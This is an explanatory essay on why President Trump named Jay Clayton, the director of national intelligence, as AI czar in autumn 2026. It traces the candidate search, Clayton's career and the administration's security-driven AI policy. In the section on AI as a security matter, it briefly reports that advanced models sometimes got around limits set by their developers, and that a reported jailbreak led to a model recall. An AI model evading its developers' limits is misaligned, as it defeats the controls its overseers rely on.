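# Why Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar

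## How Trump came to name an AI czar in autumn 2026

On October 4, 2026, President Donald Trump announced that Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, would lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on artificial intelligence. Much of the press called Clayton the new "AI czar". Clayton, a lawyer who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, had been director of national intelligence for about two months and kept that job.

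There are several possible explanations for Trump's choice, and more than one may be true. He may have wanted a problem-solver he trusted. He may have come to see AI as a security matter and turned to the official who briefs him on threats. Clayton's years as a regulator may have appealed to a White House that would rather apply old laws than pass new ones. Or Clayton may have been a convenient choice, since he was already in the administration and opposed a slowdown. To weigh these explanations, it helps to know what sort of person Trump seemed to want in September, whom else he considered, and how late Clayton's name came up.

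### The two jobs

"Czar" is Washington slang for an official who coordinates policy on one subject across many agencies on the president's behalf. The title carries no legal powers, so a czar's influence depends on access to the president and on other officials believing that the czar speaks for him.

The administration's first AI czar was David Sacks, a venture capitalist whose role also covered cryptocurrency. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* reports that Sacks helped drive a series of policy shifts while the White House published an AI action plan with more than 90 federal initiatives and Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI rules.

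Sacks left in March 2026, after his status as a special government employee, a category for temporary service, had run out. The same month Trump made him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), and a senior adviser told Fox Business that Sacks would "always be his crypto and AI czar". Reporters at Axios nonetheless treat the post as vacant from March. The disagreement matters little because the title carries no legal powers. Sacks kept talking to Trump and arguing for light regulation, and the White House had no plan to fill the job again, according to Pantazi (2026), in *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"*. Trump still had Sacks's advice when he decided in September, after six months without a czar, that he wanted one.

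As director of national intelligence (DNI), Clayton is already the president's principal intelligence adviser and the head of the intelligence community, a group of 18 agencies. Most of them sit inside other departments, especially the Pentagon, so much of the job is coordinating organisations that report day to day to someone else. The Senate must confirm a DNI, and it confirmed Clayton in July on a party-line vote, after Tulsi Gabbard resigned in May (Lotz and Curi, 2026, *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

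Being czar adds nothing to a DNI's legal authority, but the two roles have something in common. Two days after the announcement, Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Clayton was expected to bring cohesion to a divided set of officials, much as he does with the intelligence agencies. She did not say who expected this, and it may reflect how people made sense of the appointment afterwards more than why Trump made it.

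### The September search

Trump announced the job on Saturday, September 19, in a long post on Truth Social. The timing was awkward because he favoured fast AI development, while the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had all called for slowing it down. Trump had called fears of human extinction a hoax. Polls were also unfavourable to him, and congressional elections were about six weeks away. Pantazi cites a poll from that week in which 63% of US adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. In another, 61% of likely voters and 47% of Republican likely voters opposed building data centers for AI.

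Trump wrote, "I am forming the AI Force, much like I did Space Force," according to Slashdot's *Tech Industry Scratches Its Head Over Trump's 'AI Force' Proposal* (2026), which quoted Politico. Congress established Space Force, a branch of the military, in his first term. Trump promised that the government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" AI and would deal with "BAD" behavior through the existing criminal and civil justice system. He said he would soon name a czar and invited people of "High I.Q." to apply. He offered few details on what the force would do, what it would cost or which part of the government would house it.

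The post caught his own advisers by surprise, sources told Curi (2026), in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*, which appeared two days later. That makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that a candidate was already waiting. Officials and executives spent the weekend jockeying for the job, and Curi listed five names to watch:

- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human-resources agency. He had been the first employee of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.
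- Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser who had also worked at Andreessen Horowitz and had carried on Sacks's approach after Sacks left.
- Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor who hosts a podcast with Sacks.
- Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had played a part in the government's handling of Anthropic's Mythos model.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, who had fought a public battle with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

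Clayton was not on the list. He also did not fit the job as Curi's sources described it to her, which called for a "seasoned surrogate" with Silicon Valley ties who could lead an effort to rebrand AI. Either those sources misjudged what Trump wanted, or Trump changed his mind over the following week.

Another prediction in the same article was more accurate. Curi suggested that conflicts of interest might push Trump towards insiders, perhaps people with other roles in the administration, and he did choose one. Federal law bars special government employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in matters where they have a financial interest. An investor who took the job might have to sell holdings, as Sacks had begun to do in 2025, and people close to Sacks doubted that he would return. Divestment rules could also exclude anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI, both of which were preparing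 to go public. But these conflicts don't explain why Trump chose Clayton over Kupor, Cairncross and Michael, who were also insiders.

On September 22, Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had long been central to the administration's AI policy, was also in contention. Davis (2026), summarising their report, adds that Bessent had been discussing with China a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents, and that Kupor and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, were also under consideration. The next day, The News International's *Trump could tap Treasury Secretary Bessent as AI czar* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in which the agency's own sources called Bessent the leading candidate.

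On September 25, Trump ruled out Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as AI czar. He wrote on social media that Bessent would remain at the Treasury, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). He also said that Bessent did not want to be "Super Intelligence" czar, according to KSEV Radio's *President Trump Rules Out Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent For AI Czar*. Trump wanted "Super Intelligence" to be the new name for all AI, though elsewhere the term means AI far more capable than humans.

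Of these rivals, Trump is on record only about Bessent, and that record is thin. Bessent did not want the job, which suggests that somebody had sounded him out but does not establish that he was offered it. The only evidence for the others is talk from unnamed sources, which shows that people in Washington were discussing them but does not establish that Trump was. If Trump preferred Bessent, then Clayton was a second choice, which slightly changes the question of why Trump chose him. By September 22 the leading name was already a Cabinet member who would have taken on AI as a second portfolio, and whose work on AI involved China and national security. Clayton is more like Bessent in these respects than like Palihapitiya or Krishnan.

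### September 29 and the exchange with Axios

Early on Tuesday, September 29, the search appeared to have stalled. Gold (2026) wrote in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* that more than a week had passed without a concrete step towards either the force or the czar, and that it was unclear whether they were a White House priority. She mentioned Kupor as one of the names still being discussed, but did not mention Clayton.

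Trump had AI executives to lunch at the White House that day, and they signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Clayton and Sacks also attended. Afterwards Trump told reporters he wanted to pick a czar in the next three or four days.

Axios asked Trump the same day whom he wanted for the job, and he replied, "I have somebody in mind" (Curi, 2026, *Trump warms to Jay Clayton as AI czar*). Curi writes that Trump then, "when prompted", called Clayton "a good man. He's right here. That's a good idea." She doesn't report what the prompt was or who gave it, but Axios probably suggested Clayton and Trump approved.

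Curi opens by reporting that Trump told Axios Clayton would be a good AI czar. That is a fair paraphrase, but it suggests the idea was Trump's. His words were "That's a good idea," which people usually say about someone else's suggestion. Clayton was also absent from the reports of September 21 and 22 and of that same morning, so Trump may not have seriously considered him before the question. If so, he chose Clayton partly because a reporter raised the idea and Clayton happened to be standing nearby.

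But Trump's words fit the opposite account nearly as well. He may already have had Clayton in mind and been coy because he wanted to make the announcement himself. Reporters also don't usually bring up an intelligence chief's name without a reason. Someone in the administration may have been floating Clayton before Axios raised the idea, and that person could have been Trump, an aide or Clayton himself. The earlier lists don't settle the question, because lists from anonymous sources are always incomplete. Three days later, Lotz and Curi wrote that Trump "had been warming to the idea" of Clayton, who as DNI had shown that he took the security threats from AI seriously. They did not say when Trump began to favor the idea or who had prompted him.

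The exchange shows that Trump was openly receptive to Clayton by that date, but not who thought of him first. It also contains Trump's only recorded praise of Clayton for the job before the appointment. That praise concerned Clayton's character and whereabouts, and Trump did not mention intelligence work, experience as a regulator or any view about AI.

Trump also had not decided what form the job would take. In remarks outside the White House that same afternoon, he said he was thinking about "a committee of sorts" with maybe ten people. He added that they could come "from that group", apparently meaning the executives. *Tech Execs Try Not To Laugh At Trump On White House Driveway* (Christopher, 2026) reproduces the remarks as a voice-recognition transcript, and it is unclear from the transcript whether he meant the AI Force or a separate body. Five days later he announced a task force under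 four government officials.

### From the first reports to the announcement

On October 1 CBS News reported that Clayton would likely be the pick and that the administration was discussing whether he could remain DNI. Political Wire's *Trump Likely to Pick Jay Clayton for AI Czar* (2026) reprinted the passage. On October 2 sources told Lotz and Curi that he would take the czar's role as a second title and that an announcement could come that day. A White House official replied that any reporting before the president's own announcement was "baseless speculation". The White House had used the same phrase about the Bessent reports in September, so the denial did not indicate whether a report was right.

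Clayton spoke before Trump did. On the evening of October 3, Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) relayed the main points of a Wall Street Journal story that used Clayton as a source. The task force would have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine the federal government's responsibility. Counted from that weekend, the deadline falls around the start of February 2027. The Journal qualified the title, writing that Clayton "effectively becomes" the czar.

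This was much smaller than the AI Force of September 19, which Trump had compared to a branch of the military and Axios had understood as a new government agency. An agency would have needed a full-time head and probably an act of Congress, whereas a serving official can chair a group with a 120-day assignment while keeping an existing job. Nobody has reported whether the White House shrank the job first and looked for someone to do it part-time, or settled on Clayton first and cut the job to fit. The order matters for the argument from convenience, because in the first case almost any trusted official might have served.

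Trump's post followed on Sunday, October 4. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, quotes from it. Trump wrote that the task force would coordinate the government's work on AI, keep the United States ahead of other countries in "Super Intelligence", protect the interests of all Americans and improve their lives. He said many people consider the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the Internet. The task force's members would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, and would report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

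Trump does not say in any of the published extracts why he chose Clayton. The accounts of the post in Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, and in TMZ's *President Donald Trump Reveals Super Intelligence Force Staff* (2026) name the other officials but give no reason either. Clayton told the Journal that weekend that the president had asked for a group that would ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and would put the interests of the American people first. He praised his colleagues as "serious people" with experience of handling opportunities and risks. Clayton's remarks explain why Trump wanted a task force, and perhaps what its members have in common, but not why he chose the director of national intelligence to run it.

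## The view that Trump chose a trusted problem-solver

On this view, Trump chose Clayton because he trusted him to solve a problem, and Clayton's office had little to do with it. Trump had announced an AI Force that his own advisers did not expect, and two weeks later there was still no one to run it. He turned to Clayton, who had helped him out of a similar problem in June. The argument is that Trump would have chosen him even if he had still been a prosecutor in Manhattan.

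This view rests on how little Clayton's jobs under Trump have in common. Trump has picked him to regulate the securities markets, run the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan, head the intelligence community and coordinate AI policy. Clayton also sits on the president's Council on College Sports, according to *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), a news release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It is hard to think of a speciality that would qualify one person for all five. So Trump probably chose him for some reason other than subject knowledge, most likely that he trusts Clayton and thinks he is capable.

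### From Sullivan & Cromwell to the prosecutor's office

Clayton studied engineering at the University of Pennsylvania and economics at Cambridge, and earned his law degree at Pennsylvania. He became a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, where he sat on the management committee and co-headed the corporate practice and cybersecurity group. The Washington Examiner's *Trump nominates Jay Clayton as next intelligence chief amid FISA gridlock* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump later called him the "former Head of Sullivan & Cromwell". That overstates the senior position ODNI describes.

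In 2017 Trump made Clayton chairman of the SEC, and the Senate confirmed him by 61 votes to 37. He served from May 2017 to December 2020, almost all of Trump's first term. Afterwards he chaired the board of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, and the audit committee of American Express. He also went back to Sullivan & Cromwell as an adviser and taught at the University of Pennsylvania.

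Trump brought Clayton back into government as U.S. attorney for the Southern District of New York, the chief federal prosecutor for Manhattan. Clayton took the post in April 2025, according to GovCon Wire's *Jay Clayton Confirmed as Director of National Intelligence*. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer blocked his permanent confirmation, but federal judges in Manhattan let him keep serving, the Washington Examiner reports. His office prosecuted members of the Sinaloa cartel, an alleged terrorist with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Senate Majority Leader John Thune credited Clayton with supervising the drafting of the Maduro indictment. A president would want someone he trusted in charge of a case like that because it affects foreign policy.

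Still, up to this point Clayton's career looks like that of many well-connected Wall Street lawyers who move in and out of government. Trump had twice appointed him to jobs that such lawyers often get. The idea that Trump calls on Clayton when in trouble depends mostly on what happened in June 2026.

### The Pulte episode

Tulsi Gabbard resigned as director of national intelligence in May. In early June, Trump said Bill Pulte would serve as acting director until there was a permanent successor. Pulte was 38, headed the Federal Housing Finance Agency and had no national security experience, according to WNYC's *Trump names Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence*. At the housing agency, he had promoted allegations of mortgage fraud against people Trump saw as enemies. Axios's *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* cites sources who said Pulte won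 the intelligence job by promising to lay off much of the office's staff, and that Trump had always thought the office superfluous.

The Senate does not vote on acting directors, so Democrats could not reject Pulte. But the administration needed their votes to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was due to expire on June 12. Section 702 let intelligence agencies collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a separate court order for each target. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, by the government's count, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on information collected this way.

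The choice of DNI directly affects this power. The attorney general and the DNI had to write the surveillance procedures and submit them to a special court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Those procedures covered when agencies could search what they had collected, including Americans' messages with people overseas. Democrats worried that, with Pulte in charge, the administration would use sensitive intelligence against Trump's political rivals.

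Early on June 5, a procedural vote on extending the law failed in the Senate, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, CBS News reported in *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On the morning of June 11, the House rejected a three-week extension 218 to 198 and left for a recess.

Trump announced Clayton's nomination the same day, calling him "very Highly Respected" and writing that few people in the legal community were as respected. Thune immediately endorsed him as "an incredibly competent manager". Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called him "very qualified". Warner had voted for Clayton as SEC chairman in 2017, and in June he complained about the timing of the nomination. He told reporters he had "no idea why the president didn't nominate him yesterday", when the House was still in session and a deal might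 have been possible.

The nomination may not have been Trump's idea. An administration official told Axios that CIA Director John Ratcliffe had recommended Clayton. As with the September exchange that Curi reported, it is unclear who thought of Clayton first, but Trump could have trusted him even if someone else suggested him.

After Section 702 lapsed at the end of June 12, Trump held up his own nominee by cancelling Clayton's hearing hours before it was due to start and telling him not to appear, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as new intelligence czar* (2026). Senators of both parties had tried to bring the hearing forward so that Pulte would never take over. By June 17, Warner and other Democrats were holding a news conference about the delay, as a photo in Roll Call's *Wrapup* (2026) shows.

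There are two accounts of why Trump delayed the hearing. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he told the Senate to pass a bill restricting voting and threatened to block other legislation until it did. *Senate confirms Jay Clayton's as director of national intelligence* (Jalonick and Tucker, 2026) reports that he wanted Pulte to run the office for several weeks. Both may be true. The second fits what the official told Axios on the day of the nomination, that Trump still wanted Pulte to "wind down ODNI as much as possible" and leave Clayton a smaller organisation.

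Pulte had about five weeks. On July 28 he announced a fifth round of dismissals and said he had cut the staff by roughly 30% in a matter of weeks. The staff total is classified, so outsiders can only estimate it. The Philadelphia Inquirer puts it at under 1,300, down from about 2,000 at the start of Trump's second term. The Record's *Senate confirms Clayton as intel chief after delays* (2026) puts it at probably fewer than 1,000.

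Clayton finally had his hearing on July 15. Democrats pressed him to say that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, and he repeatedly answered that Biden had been "certified" as the winner. Warner said he was "bitterly disappointed" and would vote against him. On July 21 the committee approved the nomination by 9 votes to 8, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Results of Committee Executive Business Meeting* (2026). All nine votes in favour came from Republicans. The full Senate confirmed Clayton on July 28 by 51 votes to 47, along party lines. He took the oath on August 3 and thanked Trump for his "continued trust and confidence".

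### Whether the nomination solved anything

The nomination failed to save Section 702. The House had already voted, and Democrats made clear that naming Clayton did not change their position while Pulte was still about to take over. After the law lapsed, the pressure to act faded because the surveillance court's March approval of a year of collection remained valid. On the day of Clayton's hearing, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers seemed in no hurry, though they had expected the hearing to revive hopes of a bipartisan deal.

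Clayton's confirmation did not produce a deal either. In November he, the attorney general and the CIA director were still writing to Congress to ask it to restore Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and by December 4 Congress had not done so. The court's approval expires on March 17, 2027.

By then, some Democrats had come to support renewal. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Warner and Jim Himes, his counterpart on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived. Replacing Pulte may have made that easier for them. But an older dispute remained over whether agencies should need a warrant to search Americans' messages, and it divides both parties. Pulte had made renewal much harder, but no nominee could have removed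 every obstacle to it.

The nomination eventually got Pulte out of the job, but it took nearly seven weeks, mostly because Trump wanted it to. That delay counts against the idea that he brought Clayton in to end the uproar. A president whose main aim was to calm Congress would have let the hearing go ahead in June, when Warner was still friendly and Thune was promising to move quickly. Trump gave priority to the job cuts, the voting bill, or both.

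But Trump's decision to choose Clayton again in October depended on how Trump saw the events of June, and he had reason to be pleased with them. Pulte made the cuts that Trump wanted, and Clayton then took over the smaller office. Clayton stayed away from his own hearing when Trump told him to. When the hearing took place, he would not plainly contradict Trump about 2020, and he lost Democratic votes that he had seemed likely to get as a result. This conduct may well have reassured Trump, but it worried Warner, who said he came away from the confirmation process with "serious reservations" about whether Clayton would stand up to political pressure, as The Record reports.

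This is an inference, and Clayton may have had other reasons for his answers. It is still some of the better evidence that Trump trusted him, because it comes from what Clayton did under pressure a few months before the AI job came up. Bloomberg Law and others describe Clayton as someone who brings order, but "trusted" here also means that Trump had seen he would go along with a plan he had not made.

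### The praise, before and after

The language of the problem-solver argument comes mostly from two press profiles. The day after the nomination, Bloomberg Law's *Trump Taps Wall Street 'Adult in the Room' to Quell DC Uproar* (2026) said Clayton was emerging as one of the few people Trump turns to "when he's in a pickle". Rich Farley, a corporate lawyer, supplied the phrase "adult in the room" and also called Clayton "Trump's Michael Clayton", after the 2007 film about a fixer for a large New York law firm.

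This description is more useful than most profiles because it dates from June 12, before anyone could have been trying to explain an AI appointment in October, and it turned out to fit. But it had little basis at the time, since the nomination was a day old. Farley was also describing Clayton's standing among lawyers, and he is not an obvious authority on Trump's thinking. "Adult in the room" usually means someone whom other people are glad to see near a president. Trump's first choice that month was Pulte, so he was not looking for such a person from the start.

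The second profile, Semafor's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), appeared on October 19, fifteen days after Trump announced the task force. Gold wrote that Clayton had received "mostly positive marks so far in Washington" as the task force's chair, and that the group was focusing on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. The article's summary line is a quotation that calls Clayton "hyper-competent and a problem-solver with good instincts" and adds that this is "why he's so valued".

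Those last few words are the closest that anyone quoted in either profile comes to stating a motive. But the summary line does not name the speaker, whose identity is unknown. The quotation would be decent evidence of why Trump wanted Clayton if it came from a senior White House official, but little more than evidence of Clayton's reputation if it came from a former law partner or a lobbyist. It is also unclear whether "valued" means valued by Trump, his chief of staff, the AI companies or Washington at large.

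The praise for Clayton's first two weeks in the job is even weaker evidence, because he could have done well whatever Trump's reason for appointing him. People who have to deal with a new czar also have an interest in speaking well of him, especially two weeks into a 120-day review that may affect them.

The same caution applies to the praise that ODNI gathered for Clayton's swearing-in. Its release quotes 14 members of Congress, all Republicans, including Senator Bill Hagerty, who calls Clayton "a longtime friend". A few of the quotations are still informative. Senator James Lankford, who sits on the Intelligence Committee, said that running the SEC had given Clayton the experience to lead "an agency in desperate need of reorganization". Lankford was recommending him partly as a manager, which fits the problem-solver argument.

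Trump's own praise of Clayton is better evidence than anyone else's, and some of it predates the AI job. On July 31 he said of Clayton, "His whole life has been about doing a fantastic job." On the day of the confirmation he called him "outstanding in every way". Presidents say such things about most of the people they appoint, so the praise is weak evidence. Trump doesn't mention a particular problem Clayton solved for him in any of these remarks. In June he emphasized how much other people respected Clayton.

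### How far the pattern goes

Trump has given Clayton four senior posts since 2017, the last two less than four months apart, which is hard to explain unless Trump thinks well of him. These appointments are better evidence of Trump's opinion than compliments are, because a bad appointment hurts the president who made it.

It is harder to show that Trump saves Clayton for emergencies. Clayton's appointments to the SEC and the U.S. attorney's office were ordinary. Only the June nomination clearly looks like a response to an emergency, and even then Trump kept him waiting for weeks. The AI job can't count as further evidence of the pattern, because it is the choice the pattern is supposed to explain.

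The two episodes look alike in some ways. Both times, Trump made a provocative announcement without much preparation, ran into trouble, and settled on Clayton within about two weeks. The final arrangement was also more conventional than the first in each case, with a former SEC chairman instead of a housing official, and a task force of officials instead of something like Space Force.

In June, however, Trump needed a nominee whom the Senate would confirm, and Clayton's reputation among senators was a large part of his appeal. An AI czar needs no confirmation, so that reputation mattered much less in October. Clayton had also lost most of it among Democrats at his July hearing. Trump must have turned to him again for some other reason, perhaps his skill as a manager or his willingness to cooperate.

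Trust also does little to explain why Trump chose Clayton over his rivals, though it can explain why Clayton was in the running. Bessent, Kupor and Cairncross were insiders too, and Trump gave Pulte a second job on top of his first. Trump seems to like giving new work to people who already work for him, and he presumably trusted several of them.

One claim is that Trump would have chosen Clayton even if he had still been a prosecutor in Manhattan. It has some support, because Clayton held that job in June when Trump made him an intelligence chief. But Clayton was nearby when Axios asked Trump about the AI job. Even if Trump chose him for who he was, Clayton was probably at the White House that day because he was director of national intelligence. A U.S. attorney from New York would have had much less reason to be there.

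## The view that Trump chose an intelligence chief because AI is a security matter

Clayton's intelligence post put him in the right building on September 29, and it may also have been why Trump chose him. According to the security view, Trump had come to see AI largely as a matter of hackers and foreign rivals, so he gave the AI job to the official who briefs him about both.

The best case for this view starts in the spring of 2026, before Clayton became DNI, when the administration began citing security for much of what it did to restrain AI companies. In June Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the task of using secret tests to decide which AI models needed special handling. Unlike an investor or a personnel director, Clayton already had access to the government's secrets, and the NSA is one of the 18 agencies he coordinates.

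### How AI became a security matter

Trump at first used rivalry with China as an argument for leaving AI companies alone. In January 2025 he told officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced AI. The July 2025 action plan described AI as a race that the United States would win by removing regulatory barriers, as Klare recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026).

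Klare attributes the later change to several developments. Advanced models had sometimes got around the limits their developers set. In February, Anthropic had tried to stop the Pentagon from using its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. Anthropic also revealed that its Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in computer code, which could help attackers break into sensitive systems. Other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar tools or soon would.

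By early May, when Clayton was still a prosecutor in Manhattan, the White House was considering government reviews of advanced models before their release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said companies should release them only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) observed that officials were talking less about ethics or existential danger than the Biden administration had, and more about immediate risks to national security.

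The executive order Trump signed on June 2 was milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. Agencies are to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The model goes next to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together.

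Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not impose mandatory licensing. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that Trump could not have required permits without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

Four days later Trump signed a memorandum about the government's use of AI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the memorandum directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, buy from several vendors and make sure their systems are robust and controllable. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or modify an AI system without prior approval if American troops depend on it. Klare reads the memorandum partly as a response to the Anthropic dispute, since it also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy.

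### The export controls on Anthropic

In its most forceful step, the administration ordered Anthropic on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came in a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the day after Trump announced Clayton's nomination as DNI. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

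Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, so this was a recall of a product already on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the recall was apparently a response to Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials had not run a formal test or agreed on a threshold beforehand. Given the government's quarrel with Anthropic, Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

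Lawyers also doubted the controls. Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, described them as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But an essay for the Harvard Law Review points out that the Commerce Department itself does not count potential access as a release, and that a model's future answers do not exist yet. Commerce might have done better to put the models on its list of controlled items. However, in May 2025 Trump's own officials had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

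This episode matters for the security view because the administration, alarmed and with no system in place, turned to a national security law. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the episode as further evidence that the country needed a more stable regulatory system. A coordinator might also have helped, though the White House had no plan to appoint one at that point.

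The administration then pressed OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 models, and on June 26 the company confirmed that it would first offer them only to a small group of organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the June order called for, but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

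By October, AI was already a security matter without Clayton's involvement. That supports the premise of the argument, but it is harder to believe that Trump chose an intelligence chief for this reason, because very little of the security work went through the DNI. Lutnick's department imposed the export controls. Trump told the director of the NSA, which belongs to the Pentagon as well as the intelligence community, to classify models. Levi and colleagues list the officials to whom the June order gave tasks, and the DNI is not among them.

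Several of Clayton's rivals for the czar's job do appear there. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find and fix software flaws. Cairncross, the national cyber director, was to advise on both the clearinghouse and the classification of models. Even Kupor's personnel office had to find ways to hire more cybersecurity specialists. If Trump had only wanted the official most involved in AI security, Cairncross would have been a more natural choice than Clayton. Under the security view, Trump must have had a further reason to prefer the DNI, based on either what Clayton had said about AI or what his office could do.

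### What Clayton said in July

AI seems to have had little to do with Clayton's nomination as DNI. Before his hearing, the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) asked what guidance Trump had given him about the role, and he answered without describing any. In the committee's *Questionnaire for Completion by Presidential Nominees* (2026), he based his security credentials mostly on his work as a prosecutor and wrote that he had dealt with national security "episodically" at the SEC. He named financial markets, transport networks, electronic communications and social media as subjects that matter for national security, but not AI.

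Clayton also did not mention AI in his prepared opening, *Statement of Jay Clayton* (2026). The Record's *Trump's DNI pick grilled about election security, voter fraud* (2026) reports that Democrats at the July 15 hearing concentrated on elections and on whether he would be independent of Trump. AI was a side issue, but at some point, probably in reply to a senator, Clayton called it "not only an opportunity but a threat". He added that with something like that "you better get your arms around it", according to Lotz and Curi.

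In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), which uses Clayton's legal first name, Senator Michael Bennet recalled his testimony that America's adversaries should not benefit from its AI technology. Bennet asked him to support a bill under which intelligence agencies would promptly share their analysis of how adversaries use advanced AI. Clayton promised to work with the committee to keep adversaries from using advanced AI against the United States, but did not endorse the bill.

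Clayton's remarks were brief and fairly safe, and most nominees for the job could have made similar ones in 2026. But he made them more than two months before Trump announced that he wanted a czar, so he can't have been campaigning to be czar. They show that he already regarded AI as a threat the government had to manage, at a time when Trump was dismissive of the more extreme warnings. However, nobody has reported that Trump noticed the remarks or that they influenced him.

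### The "Squawk Box" interview

Clayton said more on "Squawk Box", CNBC's morning business program, in the few days after the White House lunch of September 29 and Trump's exchange with Axios. He had been a CNBC contributor from 2021 to 2024 and had appeared on the program on June 8, three days before Trump announced his nomination.

In the interview, Clayton called "super intelligence" "a national security issue" and said the AI leaders at the lunch recognised this. Lotz and Curi report that he also said nobody in that room should think a pause in American development was "a good strategy". This was a claim about what the leaders should think, and some leading AI executives had been calling for a slowdown.

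The two comments are compatible. Someone who fears Chinese AI may want American companies to guard their models more carefully and also to keep building them as fast as they can. Calling AI a security issue therefore reveals little about how cautious Clayton is. Stratfor warned in June that restricting the release and export of American models could slow innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory.

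The interview, given soon before the appointment, is good evidence that Clayton and Trump agreed in public by the end of September, but much weaker evidence that Trump was looking for someone with a security outlook. Clayton was speaking as a likely candidate, and he used Trump's new name for AI and rejected a pause that Trump also opposed. An official who wanted the job, or wanted to keep the one he had, might have said the same.

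Lotz and Curi come closest to making that connection, because they mention Clayton's concern about AI's security threats in the same sentence as Trump's growing interest in him. They do not say that his concern led to Trump's interest. Their sources may have believed it did, but the sentence could also be background about a man whom most readers did not associate with AI.

### What the office can do

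A DNI can bring information to AI policy that other officials would have to request. Suppose an American company builds a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, and the government wants to delay its release. If Chinese developers are two years behind, a delay could give hospitals and banks time to repair their systems, but if they are only two months behind, it might do little except lose the American company customers. Estimating how far behind they are is partly a job for intelligence agencies.

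Clayton can ask those agencies to work on the question and make sure the answer reaches the president. According to ODNI's *Leadership*, he oversees the national intelligence program, and his staff manage the president's daily briefing and the process for setting intelligence priorities. One of his deputies, Allison Curran, is also the chief AI officer for the intelligence community. Another part of ODNI works on economic security and emerging technologies. If the NSA and the CIA disagree about a foreign model, the DNI is supposed to help resolve the disagreement.

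But the director of national intelligence has no general power to regulate AI companies. Even as czar, Clayton cannot fine a developer, license a model or order a company to withdraw one. He has to persuade the companies or the officials who have legal authority over them. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls in June, and an intelligence assessment could have informed that decision but not replaced it.

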